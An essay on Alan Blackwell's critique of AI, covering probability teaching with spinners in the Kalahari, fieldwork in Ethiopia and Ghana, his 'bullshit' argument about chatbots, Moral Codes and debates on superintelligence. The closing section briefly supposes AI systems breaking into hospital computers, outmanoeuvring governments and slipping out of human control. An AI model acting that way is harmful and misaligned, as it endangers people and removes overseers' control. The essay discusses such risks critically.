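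According to a University of Cambridge post, Blackwell discussed on the BBC World Service how different scales of resources lead to different research questions. This is the strongest argument for the idea, and it doesn't depend on any theory of culture. But broad learning is still only a proposal in the Ethiopian paper, whose authors built no such system to compare with a conventional one.

### Cardboard spinners in the Kalahari

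The fieldwork in Namibia was about probability and centred on Tsumkwe, a town in the Kalahari desert. The Ju|'hoan people who live around the town are traditionally hunter-gatherers, and wildlife is still central to the local economy, through conservation and through tracking and guiding for tourists. *Visualising Bayesian Probability in the Kalahari*, a 2021 workshop paper by Blackwell, Bidwell and colleagues, describes hunting and gathering as a sophisticated form of data science, because people have to judge from evidence every day where to find game, water and edible plants. The researchers wanted to try out new teaching materials in Tsumkwe before anywhere richer, a strategy they call "furthest first".

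The materials covered Bayesian statistics, in which people start with an expectation, express it as a number, and revise it as evidence comes in. The longer-term aim was to make probabilistic programming languages usable by people who aren't programmers. With these languages, a user describes a situation using uncertain quantities and the computer works out what the data imply.

The team began with a cardboard "spinner", a disc with part of its area shaded. The idea came from Jenny Gage and David Spiegelhalter's book *Teaching Probability* (2016). Someone holds a pen at the centre and flicks a bent paperclip around it. If three tenths of the disc is shaded, the clip will stop on the shaded part about three times in ten. Ten flicks might easily give one or five such stops, but a thousand should give close to three hundred.

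Many of the trials dealt with conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another is true. The paper has no worked example, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that kudu, a kind of antelope, visit a waterhole on 30 nights out of 100. That is one spinner, with three tenths shaded. After a visit, a tracker finds clear prints on 80% of mornings, which needs a second spinner. When no kudu came, old or confusing marks look like fresh prints on 10% of mornings, which needs a third. Over 100 mornings:

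prints, and kudu came: 30 × 0.8 = 24 mornings

prints, but no kudu came: 70 × 0.1 = 7 mornings

chance that kudu came, given prints = 24 ÷ (24 + 7) = about 77%

Before looking at the ground, the tracker would draw a spinner with 30% shaded, and after seeing prints, one with about 77% shaded. The team discussed steps like this in Tsumkwe, asking how observations should change expectations and how large a new spinner's sectors should be. They also used spinners to explain AI that writes text. People could imagine invisible spinners inside the computer choosing the words, with sectors sized by counting words in earlier texts.

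Teachers, students, staff at the local conservancy office and the Ju|'hoan co-authors, Charlie Nqeisji and /Kun Kunta, tried the cardboard version. Blackwell published a photograph of the conservancy staff trying it, with a caption that credits the concept to Nqeisji, which is a small sign that the ideas didn't all come from Cambridge.

After the pandemic forced Blackwell and Arnold to leave, the team made a phone app with a needle that spins when the user taps it. The app records each result as a coloured tally mark and adds it to a pie chart, which gradually comes to resemble the original spinner. The team confirmed the app ran acceptably on the Android phones available in Tsumkwe. They don't report trying it with users there, or testing whether either version helped anybody understand probability better. They suggest spinners could also help people understand biased data, but say they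 didn't address this in the field.

The 2021 paper also says little about how Ju|'hoan people themselves reason about chance, although learning about this was one reason for going. Blackwell and colleagues left the fuller account to a chapter called "AI Design and Everyday Logics in the Kalahari", later published in *The Routledge Companion to Media Anthropology*. In *Translating Time*, a talk about the same project, Bidwell says that the team's conversations, games and stories about probability drew attention to how people experience and imagine time, and to what happens to that experience when someone translates it into mathematical statements. A spinner represents tomorrow's hunt as another flick of the same paperclip, but a hunter might not think of it that way.

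Much of the discussion in Tsumkwe was about educational needs and practical problems that the paper doesn't cover.

### Is three months long enough?

*Key points for an ethnography of AI* calls for commitment in the field, however brief the visit, along with trusting relationships and attention to data that are subtle, ambiguous or "absent-present". The last term seems to include what people leave out.

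The Namibian project had a strong basis for trust. The university researchers and the Ju|'hoan authors had worked together for six years through an earlier community project, so Blackwell joined a relationship that he could not have built in a month. But the 2021 paper includes a warning that the pandemic had prevented some authors from reviewing the text. It doesn't identify them, though the co-authors in Tsumkwe were presumably the hardest to reach.

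In Ethiopia, one student's remark about local problems and research is the kind of detail that ethnographers hope to find, but Blackwell, Damena and Tegegne don't say how many people they interviewed, so readers can't tell how common her view was. Blackwell's presence may also have affected what he heard. He writes that people in Bahir Dar watched him, wondered why he was there, and responded first to the colour of his skin. A student may well emphasise different things to a visiting Cambridge professor than to a friend. The two Ethiopian co-authors probably reduced this effect, but they were AI researchers at the university and had a stake in the problems they described.

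The stays were long enough for Blackwell to learn that his original frame was wrong, since that took only one good counterexample. Finding out whether Amharic speakers or the Ju|'hoansi have a different conception of intelligence is a much larger task, and would need much more evidence of what people said in their own languages.

### Ghana and Bangladesh

Blackwell's student Joycelyn Longdon has since done much longer fieldwork, in a farming community of about 200 people beside a forest reserve in Ghana's Asante region. The project uses microphones to monitor wildlife and machine learning to sort the recordings. *Building trust with marginalized communities in participatory acoustic monitoring through dynamic consent* (Longdon, Acheampong and colleagues, 2026), which Blackwell co-wrote, describes the team's close work with 12 members of the community. People worried that the microphones would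 be used for surveillance or law enforcement, and that the researchers might exploit them. The team therefore dealt with questions and concerns before any technical monitoring began. They recommend "dynamic consent", a series of activities fitted to what participants need to know before deciding whether to take part.

Longdon's design workshops in 2023 also produced an example of absent-present data. She gave people pens, crayons and pictures of local animals and asked them to design a screen for exploring the recordings. They went quiet and didn't touch the pens. Longdon took the silence as disagreement and changed her method. A discussion of Adinkra, Ghanaian symbols that stand for proverbs, lasted more than two hours instead of the planned one. On walks through the forest, people asked whether the app could bring in tourists and income. When Longdon returned with a design for this, one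 person wanted separate sections for tourists and residents, so that visitors couldn't use the maps to enter the forest without a guide.

This is the clearest case so far of local people changing what one of these projects set out to build, and it depended on a researcher who had known them for two field seasons. The change concerned the tool's purpose and who controlled it. The later design kept the same machine learning method, a standard one for grouping similar sounds.

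Another of Blackwell's students, Abdullah Hasan Safir, is studying cultural bias in AI in the context of Bangladesh. The University of Cambridge says his doctorate, still in progress, aims to produce a framework for designing generative AI with room for non-Western ways of knowing. Safir's 2025 paper with several colleagues is based on nearly 6,000 publications on AI ethics from 1960 to 2024 rather than on fieldwork, according to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices 'marginalised in AI Ethics'* (2025). Of the top 50 institutions, 44 were in Europe or North America and none was in sub-Saharan Africa, which supports Blackwell's complaint that criticism of AI is as concentrated in wealthy countries as AI itself.

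## How does the proposal support Blackwell's criticism of AI hype, and has that criticism held up?

Blackwell's African fieldwork was over well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). After the release he began to write more for the general public. He had already made much of his argument about chatbots in the 2021 papers, where he was writing about older systems.

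### Films, investors and "bullshit"

In the Ethiopian paper, Blackwell, Damena and Tegegne offer a flippant definition of AI as the attempt to "make computers work the way they do in the movies". They recall students who had seen *Minority Report* and wanted people to control computers by waving their hands in the air, which looked impractical even in the film. Blackwell and his colleagues also suggest that AI might be a branch of literature, since a project starts with somebody imagining a computer that behaves differently, and most of the work is typing text. Which imagined machines get built then depends on money. They think that many leading systems serve to capture attention and sell things, and that these activities have become models of intelligence, as chess was for von Kempelen's audience.

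People have complained about those who sell AI since the field began. Blackwell recalls in a note to "Ethnographic artificial intelligence" that Donald MacKay, himself a pioneer of AI research, criticised the "merchants of automata" in a 1954 address to psychologists.

Blackwell's best-known contribution to this tradition is a blog post of November 2023, "Oops! We Automated Bullshit". Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had just held a summit on AI and interviewed Elon Musk on television. Blackwell argued that Britain would gain more from regulating bullshit than from regulating AI. He took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it. ChatGPT had learned from huge archives that mixed facts with nonsense, and Blackwell pointed out that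 no part of it checked which was which. He also drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing them consider pointless. More than 30% of British workers thought their own job contributed nothing of value, and Blackwell expected ChatGPT to be good at that kind of work, such as writing reports that nobody needs.

Three philosophers, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, made a similar case the following year. In the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), they distinguish two ways a model could be a bullshitter and argue that chatbots are clearly bullshitters in at least one of them. A reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent. That seems right if indifference to truth is an attitude, because a program may have no attitudes. The Language Log post ends by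 suggesting "bullshit by proxy", which would let critics attribute the indifference to the people who build and sell the chatbot. Blackwell could accept that, since they are mostly the people he criticizes.

Blackwell later applied his complaint about hidden workers to LLMs as well. In 2021 he and his Ethiopian colleagues described the use of uncredited labellers as "institutionalized plagiarism". By 2024 he was objecting that companies promote an LLM as though it were the author of the knowledge they had fed into it. His own work provided an example. When a science policy newsletter asked him for a more scholarly version of the "bullshit" post, he gave the job to Anthropic's LLM, Claude. A human copy editor then made over 100 changes, and Blackwell admits that this person spent more time on the article than he did. The article appeared under Blackwell's name, and the copy editor remained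 anonymous.

Blackwell returned to the subject of neglected people in June 2026. In "Would you sell your (nano)soul?", a post on the University of Cambridge website, he complains that AI researchers love discussing the ethics of machine consciousness when humans have consciousness too. A post from March 2026 compares working across cultures with working across academic disciplines, so he is still interested in the cross-cultural work that took him to Bahir Dar.

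### *Moral Codes*

In Ethiopia, Blackwell was looking for a different kind of AI, but in *Moral Codes: Designing Alternatives to AI* (Blackwell, 2024) he turns to programming instead. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Alan F. Blackwell, "Moral Codes"*, he finds a fundamental flaw in AI's research agenda and thinks people need better languages for telling computers what to do. The book's title is an acronym for More Open Representations, Access to Learning, and Control Over Digital Expression. According to an announcement McCarty sent to his mailing list, the book starts from the idea that people must be able to instruct computers, understand what they are doing, and change them "on our own terms".

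Suppose a school secretary wants to remind every family that hasn't returned a form. She could ask a chatbot to do it and trust that it gets it right, or she could write a one-line rule in a spreadsheet, which she can read, correct and pass on to whoever has the job next. The rule is an open representation of what the computer will do. Writing it takes some education, which is why the literary scholar Christopher Newfield, whom Downes quotes, reads the book as a call to organise ways for large numbers of people to learn everyday programming.

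The chapter closest in subject to the African work is "Making Code Less WEIRD". Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that supply most of their experimental subjects. Papers from the Namibian project kept appearing outside the book long after the fieldwork ended. Blackwell says that "Computing a Pluriversal Future", which he wrote with Bidwell and Nqeisji in 2025, compares Western approaches to machine learning and probabilistic programming with the storytelling traditions of the Ju|'hoansi. In a 2023 project, he and his student Benjamin Mutua also used stories to teach probabilistic models and tried the method with university classes in Kenya.

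Some recent evidence suggests that people can build their own tools. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, describes how researchers from Liverpool and Cambridge have been helping the council in South Cambridgeshire to design, run and maintain its own planning software. It argues that nurses and teachers could do the same in their own work, without one of the largest and most expensive models. This supports Blackwell's case for local control, but offers less support for his wish for less AI, since ai@cam also hopes that small businesses will adopt AI.

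A bigger difficulty for the book is that LLMs have become very good at programming. The secretary can now describe her rule in ordinary English and receive working code. Blackwell saw some of this coming, and one chapter is called "How Can Stochastic Parrots Help Us Code?", after a critics' nickname for LLMs. There is now less reason to learn to write all code by hand. But the secretary still needs to be able to read the rule, or she won't know whether it also sends reminders to families who have left the school. The case for open representations may get stronger as models write more software, because there will be more code that no person has read.

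### Who gains from AI, and who defines it?

In April 2025 Blackwell published a post called "AI is a Business Model, not a Technology" on the University of Cambridge website. He had spent six years in the early 1990s finding out what clients wanted and building it for them. In the post he asked how an engineer doing that job would have designed a system to maximise inequality, and whether his profession had done this. Inequality is here what the client ordered or, in the terms of *Objective Functions*, the quantity the system maximises.

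There is good evidence that a few organisations control AI. Blackwell observed in 2024 that the advances behind LLMs came first from corporate laboratories, which had the money, the computers and the data. In late 2026 that is still broadly true of the most capable models. These companies also have considerable freedom to say what they are aiming at, because artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found. But the criticism needs correcting on geography. In 2021 Blackwell and his co-authors described AI as a field built almost entirely by North America and defined by the West. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now make some of the world's leading models, so critics can no longer assume that the dominant companies are all Western.

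There is also evidence that automated systems can harm people who already have little power. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, discusses software the Dutch government used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials presented it as objective, data-driven scoring that would replace caseworkers' discretion. The tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of them from immigrant families, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. O'Sullivan argues that such systems often build old inequities into code that looks neutral, and that marginalised people have most to fear when the technology works as its designers intended. Blackwell makes a very similar point about arrests as "ground truth".

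It doesn't follow that AI as a whole increases inequality, let alone maximises it. To know that, we would have to compare what owners, workers and users have gained and lost, and one disastrous benefits system isn't enough evidence. A woman in rural Ethiopia who gets reliable answers about her pregnancy in Amharic might gain more from an LLM than a Cambridge professor does, even if most of the profit goes to companies in California. Blackwell's claim about control is much better supported than his suggestion about AI's overall effect on inequality.

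### Conversation, gold rushes and AI winters

Blackwell's claims about what AI can do have held up less well. In the Ethiopian paper, he, Damena and Tegegne explained why language research in Bahir Dar was still worthwhile when Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri already answered spoken questions. They argued that a machine able to keep up a natural conversation would be close to passing the Turing test, that this seemed "very distant", and that the products were often "disappointingly stupid in practice". The last criticism was probably fair in 2019.

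The 2021 judgement was wrong within a few years. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran the test with three participants, as Turing had proposed. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the real person. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. GPT-4.5 did much worse without the character, and five minutes is short. But people now talk to chatbots for hours, and Blackwell had accepted even before this experiment that AI had largely met Turing's challenge.

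The same paper compares the popularity of deep learning to a gold rush. Earlier rushes had usually ended in an "AI winter", when disappointed investors and funding agencies withdrew. The comparison encourages readers to expect another winter, though the paper doesn't predict one.

None has come. The systems that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades all rely on deep learning, and investment has grown enormously. Researchers who kept working on deep learning achieved far more than the authors expected. Investors could still lose a great deal of money, as they did in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, but the trains kept running after that crash, and the models would keep working after a fall in AI shares. The argument for broad learning can survive this, because a university with little data still has a reason to try other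 methods, but it can no longer depend on deep learning reaching its limits.

Blackwell's 2023 remark that nothing in ChatGPT checks for truth is also out of date for some tasks, because many current systems look up sources, run the code they have written, or use a proof checker. No similar check exists for a reference letter or a company's statement of its values, and a model can still fill either with fluent nonsense. Blackwell's later work gives some grounds for optimism even here. He and three colleagues used the design principles behind chatbots to make what he calls "an accurate bullshit detector". If software can recognise bullshit, developers could presumably train their models to produce less of it.

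### Does this make fears of powerful AI a mistake?

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. The classic argument for expecting it comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) quotes. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Ray Kurzweil later popularised a hopeful version of the idea in his bestsellers.

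In the 2021 article Blackwell cites two early writers on superintelligence, Kurzweil (*The Singularity Is Near*) and Vernor Vinge (a 1993 paper). But superintelligence isn't part of the argument as he states it in the abstract, or as he and his colleagues summarise it in the Ethiopian paper. We can't tell from the citations whether he thought Kurzweil and Vinge were wrong about the danger, the timing or the whole idea.

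Blackwell's tone is often dismissive, but in the passages below he doesn't argue that powerful AI must be safe because intelligence is a cultural idea. A reader could still use his argument that way, by reasoning that if general intelligence is only an idea some cultures hold, superintelligence can't exist and there is nothing to fear. Blackwell comes closest to this in 2024, when he describes asking academic publishers for a technical definition of the AI they wanted to regulate. Some referred him to official definitions broad enough to cover the thermostat on his boiler. Others described future systems that Blackwell thought they had taken from marketing or science fiction. He concluded that legal enforcement would fail without a clear boundary between "routine functions, dangerous hazards, and science fiction". Because he separates dangerous hazards from science fiction, he isn't saying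 that all the dangers are fictional. In *Moral Codes*, according to the announcement that McCarty circulated, he declines to pursue either "utopian or dystopian versions of the Turing Test", which is a decision about what to work on rather than a claim that AI is safe.

He would be wrong if he did, because a system can be dangerous whatever we call it. The Dutch benefits software ruined families even though nobody thought it had general intelligence. A program that breaks into hospital computers does the same damage whether or not anthropologists consider it intelligent. Good's argument depends on machines being better than people at designing machines, and engineers can test for that without settling what intelligence is.

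Blackwell's best answer would be that the fear still depends on a hidden belief in one general capacity. People see a model prove a theorem and assume that it will soon be able to outmanoeuvre a government, as if both required more of the same ability. If these are separate abilities, valued and measured in different ways, then each feared ability needs its own evidence, and success in mathematics is little evidence of political skill. This is a good reason to distrust predictions of human extinction based on a single test score. The argument is less reassuring than it would have been in 2021, because a single model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a persuasive conversation. Even if the abilities are separate in principle, one system may gain several of them together, and it wouldn't need all of them to do serious harm.

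A critic might also point out that enthusiasts and pessimists both treat current models as steps towards something much more powerful. The investor Marc Andreessen says that AI will save the world, while the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called in March 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Companies can profit from the impression that much more powerful AI is coming, but that doesn't make it false.

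Blackwell's programme doesn't depend on the pessimists being wrong. Good had added that his machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Blackwell, who wrote *Moral Codes*, also wants people to keep control of their machines, but would rather they didn't have to rely on the machine to explain how. He and the pessimists disagree over policy. A law against bullshit might improve chatbots and political speeches, but it wouldn't stop an AI system from breaking into a hospital's computers, because the code for that has to be accurate to work.
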